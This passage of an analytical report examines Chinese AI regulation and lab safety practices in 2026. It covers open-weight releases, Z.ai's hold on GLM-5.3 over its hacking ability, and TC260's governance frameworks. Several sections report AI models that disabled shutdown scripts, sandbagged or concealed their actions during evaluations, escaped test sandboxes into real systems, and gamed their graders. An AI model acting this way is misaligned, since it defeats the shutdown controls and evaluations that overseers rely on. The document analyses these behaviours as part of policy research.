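Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to treat the release of model weights. Officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably didn't find the risk unacceptable. That inference is reasonable, although they may have thought mainly about the risk to China, or not examined the models closely. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a clampdown, because anyone who used an open model to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, where the state checks identities and monitors what users write. Webster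 thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason.

If that is right, Beijing could restrict open weights over a hazard that Western governments also fear. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos already worry Chinese officials and have prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Refusing a licence could keep such a model from being published, but it could not undo the release of Kimi K3, which people around the world have already downloaded.

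## How fast the labs release and what precautions they take

If regulation were holding China's frontier labs back, they should lose ground when Beijing tightens its rules and catch up when it relaxes them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces how Beijing has tightened and relaxed its policy since 2017. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and control when they feel strong.

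### Tightening and loosening since 2017

| Period | China's position | Policy towards AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up in AI, with growth around 6.5% a year | Heavy state investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Ahead in facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softened Interim Measures; general AI law postponed |
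| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Labelling rules and closer control of DeepSeek, alongside a drive to spread AI through the economy |

In the second period, Beijing showed how severely it can punish technology companies. It stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and crippled the private tutoring industry. After ChatGPT's release, it became much more accommodating. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes to the harsh draft of the Interim Measures, Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones, and the CAC accepted many of them. The state planning agency, whose main concern is the economy, signed the final text directly after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence.

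Singer and Sheehan also cite the filing figures as evidence that the CAC had become confident it could control what chatbots write. The annual total rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, but the Interim Measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. Their other explanation for the easing is more convincing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does the Party less harm than a post that goes viral.

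Their theory fits the past well but, as they acknowledge, predicts little about the present, because China's AI companies now look strong while its economy looks weak. Policy has been lenient in some ways and strict in others. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC did not rush to issue more binding rules after the Interim Measures and kept its influence through TC260's guidance. By the summer of 2026, however, the labs also faced ethics review and the rules on companions, while the CAC was completing more filings than ever.

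### Releases in 2026 and the distance to American labs

The labs kept releasing models while these rules accumulated. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Webster notes that observers have predicted since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that the labs would be forced to move to closed models, but the labs have continued to release open ones.

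That summer, new rules on human-like services did lead two frontier labs to withdraw products. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba withdrew the agent features of its Qwen chatbot until it could work out how to comply, and that ByteDance then did the same with Doubao. Both companies acted before the rules took effect on 15 July, which suggests that large labs take a binding rule seriously even when they aren't yet sure how to meet it. The rules didn't hold up the release of Moonshot's frontier model Kimi K3, which the company announced on 16 July.

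How far the labs trail their American rivals depends on the skill being measured. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A month later, Uren used the joint US–UK evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability to place the model about six months behind the American frontier. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this tied Kimi K3 and was three points below Claude Opus 5. That gap is small, given that Z.ai had gained seven points since GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was much further behind on general knowledge and on building software exploits.

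### Chips as the larger obstacle

The labs mostly blame a shortage of chips. Uren quotes the journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, who toured Chinese labs in May 2026 and heard from nearly every researcher that their company lacked the computing power to train and run its models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, practitioners told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Graylin concluded that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

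Such complaints would be weak evidence on their own. A Chinese researcher risks nothing by criticising American export controls to a foreign visitor, but could hurt their company by criticising the CAC. Researchers may also know little about filings, which lawyers and compliance staff handle. Some developers did tell Graylin that they find the existing rules burdensome.

The stronger evidence is that a shortage of chips limits training, while the generative AI filing delays only the public launch. GLM-5.3 also looks like the product of a company that has to economise on computing power. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, the later stage that teaches an existing model particular skills. Post-training usually takes far less computing power than training a new base model, but it does less for general knowledge,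 where GLM-5.3 is relatively weak. Z.ai may also have kept the old base model simply to release quickly.

We can't separate the effects of regulation and chip supply by looking at when the labs progressed. US restrictions on chip exports in October 2022 had a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions. The labs caught up while Beijing was relaxing its rules and chips were less scarce than many had feared. In 2025, both the rules and the chip supply tightened. Singer and Sheehan mention that a shortage of high-end chips may have delayed DeepSeek's planned R2 model.

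A more direct measure of how much regulation delays releases would be the time between a model appearing abroad and its maker offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC's notices can't be used to calculate this, because they list services rather than model versions.

Beijing also restricts the labs outside its rules on generative AI. According to reports that Singer and Sheehan cite, officials in Zhejiang screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees have handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. These measures could slow a lab by keeping out money, or help it by keeping its engineers from leaving. They protect Chinese technology, but nothing in the reports suggests that they make DeepSeek's models safer.

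### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released R1, sixteen Chinese companies announced a set of AI safety commitments. Singer and Sheehan, who don't list the companies, found the commitments substantially similar to those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The similarity suggests that the Chinese companies were following an international example more than the CAC, whose rules did not require such commitments.

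The commitments carry no penalty, so they matter only if companies act on them, and there is little public evidence that companies did. SemiAnalysis found few published safety results. Its count is a slightly unfair test of the commitments because it starts in 2021, before they were made, but a strong response would have produced a higher number.

Four months after the commitments, Alibaba gave one of the fullest accounts of a Chinese lab's precautions, in a report written with a standards institute under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises the report. During training, Alibaba fine-tunes its models on examples chosen to suit Chinese regulations and culture. Before release, it attacks them on Moyu, a platform that simulates real use, and with a program that generates multilingual, multi-turn attacks. After release, it answers common questions from a library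 of approved answers and uses software to screen the rest.

Concordia AI notes that many of these techniques are the same ones Western labs use. However, Alibaba used them mostly to comply with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks. Its attack program could probably also have tested whether a model would help with a nerve agent, but the rules gave Alibaba no reason to do so.

### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

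On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

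Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in closed environments. But the model also got better at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on one benchmark of this ability. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A regulator who looked only at new base models would have missed the change, because Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on an old one.

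Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after a hold about three days longer than the eleven days Moonshot took with Kimi K3. The comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai, which used the time for additional security checks, but it shows that the company gave up little by waiting. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available to subscribers and through Z.ai's API from the start, so the company could sell access before it released the weights.

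The public waiting period also didn't cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. While the main model's weights were still unavailable, Z.ai confirmed that an anonymous model already popular with developers was GLM-5.3 Flash, and released its weights under the permissive MIT licence. Flash may well be less dangerous, since it has 320 billion parameters and the main model has 753 billion.

Two weeks can help if defenders use them to fix flaws. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Open access has also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models' guardrails had blocked its requests. But some of the flaws the GLM models found were in the Linux kernel and other very widely used software, and two weeks is not long to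 write a fix and get everyone to install it.

Z.ai's safeguards are of limited use once the weights are public. The company built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to the downloaded model, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used it. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they wrote for Anthropic, a direct competitor.

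GLM-5.3 is also harder to run than a typical downloadable model. Cornelißen (2026) calls its hardware requirement of at least 217 gigabytes "brutal". Even so, Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of it in one month.

Z.ai also dropped the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. Under the new terms, anyone may run, modify and sell services based on GLM-5.3, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion needs a security review before hosting the model for others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The threshold covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, and exempts the small hosts that are most likely to ignore misuse, so it may be as much about competition as safety.

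### Who wanted the hold?

No rule required it. The generative AI filing doesn't cover published weights, and the export registration duty came seven weeks after the release.

Officials may have encouraged it. Earlier that summer, the commerce ministry had talked to Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limits on foreign access. FDD (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, interprets those talks as a sign of growing concern in Beijing about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. But lab leaders told Graylin in July that the government was not pressuring them to close their weights. Graylin suggests that they may not have been informed, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that Beijing was considering something narrower than a general move to closed models. The first explanation can't apply to Z.ai if it attended the talks. The third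 is compatible with a request to test a model before publishing it, but no public source reports one.

Z.ai had enough reasons of its own to delay the release. Anthropic had already given trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, so Z.ai had a reputable precedent to follow. A short delay could also help persuade Beijing and Washington, which were both considering restrictions on open weights, that the labs could manage the risk themselves. Warning the public about a model's hacking ability also advertises the model. Z.ai seems most likely to have chosen the delay itself, with both governments in mind.

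Beijing could fairly easily make this kind of precaution mandatory. Compliance Week argues that regulators could attach access conditions to a model's registration and require developers to disclose advanced cyber abilities. This would require new standards but no new legal theory. Until regulators act, Z.ai could publish its next model the day it is announced without breaking any rule on generative AI.

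### Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Other labs took precautions in the same months. Concordia AI reported in late October that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber use of Kimi, three months after the company had published the weights of Kimi K3. The Interim Measures may partly explain this, because they require providers to act against users in China who break the law. The timing would also fit official pressure, since the draft export controls of 16 October singled out AI-written malicious code. But Moonshot also had commercial reasons, because the American and British governments had just shown that Kimi K3 could attack a small company's network.

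ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in August, on the same level as its Seed model team and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes mostly data work: finding and cleaning training data, generating synthetic data and evaluating quality. The reported tasks don't include testing for dangerous capabilities. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. ByteDance needs this work to meet the data duties in the Interim Measures and the national standard, but would need much of it anyway to train good models.

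In October, Concordia AI also covered how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking in AI agents. Labs train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, but an agent sometimes gets the reward without doing the work, for example by altering the test that checks its code. To address the same problem, Z.ai uses a separate AI agent to grade each attempt. It accepts the grader's verdicts only if the grader passes a correct solution and fails an untouched or unfinished one.

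This research is relevant to loss of control, because a system that has learned to cheat its grader may not do what its operators intend. No Chinese rule requires the research, and the most obvious motive is commercial, since customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. DeepSeek's decision to commission Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, which produced unflattering findings about shutdown, is harder to explain as product development. Of these measures, it looks most like a precaution taken for the sake of safety, although a lab with foreign customers also gains from an outside audit.

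### Safety as compliance

After visiting Shanghai, Graylin had the impression that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information. They paid little attention to biological, chemical and similar weapons, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities. This is one visitor's account of conversations with people he doesn't name, but it agrees with Alibaba's report from the year before and with the small number of published safety tests.

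They also predate most of the cases above. Z.ai's hold, Moonshot's curbs and DeepSeek's assessment all came in the three and a half months after the conference, and all went beyond what the CAC's tests cover. Graylin's description therefore seems right about the labs' usual habits but too sweeping for the second half of 2026, at least on hacking. None of the labs is known to have held a model back over concerns about biological weapons.

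Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference for Asia Society, was more impressed. He believed Chinese thinking on AI safety had developed considerably in a year and pointed to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem, to be tested throughout a model's development. But he was describing research institutes more than commercial labs. He found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba before release, or that its findings automatically affect the CAC's approval.

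Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make the labs less careful, because a company short of computing power tests less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but thorough tests of an agent do use a lot of computing power. A lab that treats safety as a matter of compliance would probably cut the tests no regulator requires before the ones it needs for its filing.

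Alibaba and ByteDance took popular features offline rather than risk breaking a rule about AI companions, so they would probably also obey a binding rule about weapons or hacking. Without such a rule, much depends on informal signals. Singer and Sheehan think that many labs used to be largely free to set their own frontier safety policies, but that the Party's closer attention since DeepSeek's success may make them reluctant to go against what it seems to want.

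## What official frameworks and leaders say about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have written a good deal about the catastrophic risks that their binding rules leave out, but mostly in documents that labs don't have to follow. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 publishes every September during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

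To draft version 3.0, TC260 brought together two bodies from the regulator, the CAC (a research academy and the data and technology support centre), along with other research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, so at least one frontier lab contributed to guidance meant for labs.

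Version 1.0 sorted risks into inherent risks, which are faults in the technology itself, and application risks, which come from how people use it. Version 2.0 added a third group, derivative (or secondary) risks, for the technology's wider effects on society, and version 3.0 kept all three.

### Loss of control

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle, which a later commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), covers both versions.

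Those passages concern a hypothetical machine. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters also describe what existing models have reportedly done. Citing industry reports, they list three kinds of behaviour:

- After a user ordered a shutdown, a model kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- On discovering that it was in an evaluation, a model deliberately performed worse or concealed its actions to get a better result.
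- To raise its test score, a model exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name the models. The third case closely resembles what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but Chinese models have behaved in similar ways. Concordia AI found DeepSeek V4 Pro rewriting shutdown scripts, and The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a British testing sandbox in August.

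The drafters list this behaviour alongside hallucination among the inherent risks, so they treat it as a defect in today's models. They list a general escape from human control separately, among the derivative risks. A neighbouring entry attributes unreliable safeguards partly to insufficient "safety alignment" during training, which leaves a model without properly internalised safety rules.

TC260 also warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less trustworthy. This could affect the CAC's tests, because officials question chatbots through test accounts before launch. A model that recognised those accounts might answer them differently than it answers the public.

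The Chinese text says that AI has "already" shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The summary printed with the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) says only that AI "may" show this trend. A lab would use AI to improve its next model mainly in internal research, which the Interim Measures exempt.

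Version 3.0 also commits to studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The sentence doesn't specify the risks, a deadline or anything the norms would forbid. Elsewhere, the document calls for international agreement on preventing agents from getting out of control, and names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a place for talks on AI safety. The paragraph that mentions catastrophic risk also makes innovation and development the "first priority".

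### Weapons, cyberattacks and open weights

Geopolitechs notes that Version 1.0 already covered the danger that AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 went into more detail, warning that extremists and terrorists might acquire such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It proposed excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training.

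Keeping dangerous material out of the training data only partly addresses the warning. A model that wasn't trained on a dangerous paper can still find it through a search and explain it to the user, so a lab would also have to control what its model retrieves.

Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own category. TC260 warns that people can now launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. A third entry warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might break the rules, form the intention to attack and carry it out without being asked. In serious cases, this could cause large incidents without warning.

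Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Its drafters warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that faults in a base model can spread to everything people build on it. In response, they proposed only stronger assessment of how such faults spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

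In version 3.0, TC260 warns more specifically that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update all the copies at once. The same entry criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprinted state television interview, the new version also draws red lines for downloading and using open models. Such rules address users, not the lab's irreversible decision to publish the weights.

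### What developers should do

Officials who presented version 3.0 said in broad terms that companies should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and retirement, set up internal controls and emergency procedures, and keep testing as the technology changes. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, quotes a researcher at the CAC's academy as saying that, for this testing, companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review and spot-check them.

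Version 2.0 contained more specific measures, over thirty by Geopolitechs' count. TC260 recommended that labs be able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs during operation. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also said humans should make the final decision at critical stages.

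The cases in version 3.0 show a weakness in that last group. A shutdown button is of little use if the model can edit the shutdown script, as some models reportedly have done. The control would have to run somewhere the model cannot reach, and somebody would have to check this before deployment.

None of these measures is compulsory. Wen Yuheng, an AI law specialist at the China University of Political Science and Law, said so in the interview carried by 华侨网, but added that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise a company. CAC officials have wide discretion over filings, so a lab that expects to need their goodwill may prefer not to ignore a document they helped produce. There is no public case of officials refusing or delaying a filing because a lab had ignored the framework.

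Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre also told 央广网 that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Better guardrail tests could help prevent the misuse of weapons knowledge, though Wang did not mention weapons or loss of control.

### Emergencies and agents

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies that resemble China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents. Under the guidelines, companies that provide AI services prepare response teams and drills, monitor their models, contain an incident by suspending or retraining the service, report it to regulators and review what went wrong.

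The guidelines cover three types of incident: illegal or harmful content, breaches of data security, and attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model. They rank severity in four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives examples of the top two levels: large-scale misinformation that threatens national security for the first, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data for the second.

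A chatbot that shares hacking techniques counts as a content incident. The newsletter found no reference to loss of control or to dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks. An agent that broke into another company's servers would be hard to classify, because the category for attacks mainly covers attacks on AI systems rather than by them. Still, the reporting channels would be useful in a worse emergency, and adding a new type of incident is easier than building channels after an emergency has happened.

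In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, according to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks on the list, the phrase probably refers more to agents that malfunction while working than to agents that seek power, but being able to interrupt agents would help in both cases.

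TC260's 90-page report on agent safety identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China. The first is a basic security framework for agents. The proposals also cover testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents working together.

### What the leaders have said

In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control" and asked officials to pay close attention to its inherent and derivative risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the term to future technologies in general.

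Premier Li Qiang had said at the same conference a year earlier that humans should always control AI, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) records. In June 2026 he warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

Xi's two categories of risk, inherent and derivative (内生 and 衍生), are also two of the three in version 2.0, which included preventing loss of control ten months before the speech. The leadership seems to have adopted the technical committee's terms. That makes it less likely that the phrase was improvised for foreign guests, but this doesn't show how much Xi cares about any one risk. In version 3.0, the inherent risks range from models that deceive their evaluators to foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

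The CAC followed in September with warnings about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, Concordia AI reported on the 10th. The biology warning is especially interesting because the CAC runs the filing system and could start testing models for biological risks.

Three days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Part of Beijing's concern about AI and hacking is therefore about foreign models. Restraining DeepSeek or Moonshot would not address that concern, and officials might conclude that Chinese labs should build similar models for defence.

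### How guidance can harden

A non-binding document can become an obligation in stages. TC260 first describes a risk in the framework. It then decides which standards are needed, and a working group writes them. The standard binds labs in practice once the CAC uses it to judge filings.

The standard behind the security assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, shows that the later stages work. It began as a TC260 technical document and took effect as a national standard 21 months later. The earlier stages can be quick. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that frontier risks had entered the technical plans. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding requirements much faster than the United States does with NIST's comparable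 guidance.

The table shows how far this has gone for each risk.

| Risk | Guidance | Standard or technical document | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated fakes | Framework 1.0 | Labelling standards, 2025 | Labelling measures, September 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Framework 2.0 | No standard came first | Companion rules, July 2026 |
| Faulty or hijacked agents | Agent guidelines; framework 3.0 | Eight standards proposed | None specific to agents |
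| Biological and chemical weapons | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | One sentence in February 2024, later dropped | None specific to AI models |
| Cyberattacks | Framework 3.0 | Brief mention in the emergency guidelines | Ban on exporting some AI-written malicious code, in draft |
| Loss of control | All three frameworks | No test | A question in ethics review, without a set test |

Only the risks in the first two rows have a dedicated binding rule, and neither is a catastrophic risk. This agrees with China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), which attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling and to new rules for particular sectors. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists six subjects of regulation, which range from recommendation algorithms to human-like services and do not include dangerous capabilities.

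Labelling is also a poor example of the framework's influence, although Sheehan and Singer use it as one, because the deep synthesis provisions already required labels in January 2023, well before version 1.0. The companion rules are a better example. TC260 warned about emotional dependence in September 2025, the CAC published a draft that December, and the final rules took effect ten months after the warning. The CAC may have been working on them already, in which case the framework was more an early sign of the policy than its cause. Either way, Beijing can regulate a new hazard within a year when it wants to.

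With weapons, the movement was in the opposite direction, out of TC260's technical document and into the framework.

Risk grading shows how slow the normal route can be. Version 2.0 of the framework proposed grading AI by its level of intelligence, its use and the scale of its use. Ten days later, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard. The draft did not appear until July 2026, ten months after the framework. It would grade applications, but not necessarily the models underneath.

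DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that version 1.0 of the framework suggested rules for systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached a set threshold. This older idea has made even less progress within China. The nearest equivalent since then is the compute threshold in the draft export controls, which doesn't apply to models that stay in China.

The ethics review measures may be a quicker way to turn a concern in the frameworks into a binding requirement. They already require committees to consider whether people can control a system, but do not specify how to assess this. Two institutes linked to the industry ministry plan supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, according to AI Safety in China. If those standards included a shutdown test, it would become part of a binding review that starts before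 training, without any change to the CAC's filing system.

### How worried are officials?

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment, see real progress on catastrophic risk. They argue that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because TC260 releases it at a domestic event and the committee's earlier guidance has led to Chinese standards. But they think concern about political content has been the main driver of the binding rules and will probably remain so, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk.

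Version 3.0 was released ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump. TC260 had published the two earlier versions in the same part of September, so the summit doesn't explain the date, though it may have influenced the wording.

Concordia AI's newsletter has followed the same trend, from the "frontier risks" in version 1.0 to the CAC's warnings two years later. It has also reported signs of more limited concern. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over highly general AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The government's arms control white paper mentioned the misuse of AI involving dual-use chemicals but not other weapons or cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it can observe the process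 closely but may have some interest in presenting it as important.

After visiting Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin reports in Asia Society's collection that regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. He expects proposals about loss of control to make no progress with them, and thinks cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me".

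Triolo and Graylin may be describing different people, since Triolo wrote largely about research institutes. Both visited in July, two months before the CAC's warnings and version 3.0. Graylin's account of what regulators do still fits the filing system, which requires no test for any catastrophic risk. His view that concern about loss of control has little traction looks weaker after September, at least as a description of the people who write guidance.

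Arcesati instead questions what Chinese leaders mean by control. They have used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech defined human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati therefore isn't sure that Xi was worried about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, sees a meaningful change in China's stance now that Chinese models are near the frontier, but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic.

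In Version 3.0, TC260 describes models that hide their abilities from evaluators and models that disable their own shutdown. Both are standard examples of misalignment, so the CAC's experts evidently understand the problem. It is unknown whether Xi does, or whether he would slow a Chinese lab because of it.

Another speech or a fourth version of the framework would be weak evidence that officials are worried, because officials who want to look responsible abroad would also use stronger language. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China makes a more useful prediction in DigiChina, that there will be more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what labs may release. Arcesati would watch whether technical safety research speeds up or the state simply tightens its control of the industry.

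The new agent standards should give fairly early evidence of which risks leaders have in mind. If Graylin is right, the standards will deal mostly with data leaks, permissions and forbidden content. If leaders mean human control in the broad sense, the standards will require users to approve important decisions, as the May guidelines already do. Standards meant to address misalignment would have to include tests of whether an agent accepts shutdown and behaves the same way when it has no sign that it is being monitored.

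The best evidence on weapons would come from the filing process. Lawyers who guide companies through it might start to report official questions about pathogens, or the CAC might return a filing because the model answered such questions too well. In October, Hu Naying proposed independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, which would go further. If the CAC required such a test for filing and a frontier lab had to delay a launch because of it, it would be hard to argue that the regulator cares only about content.
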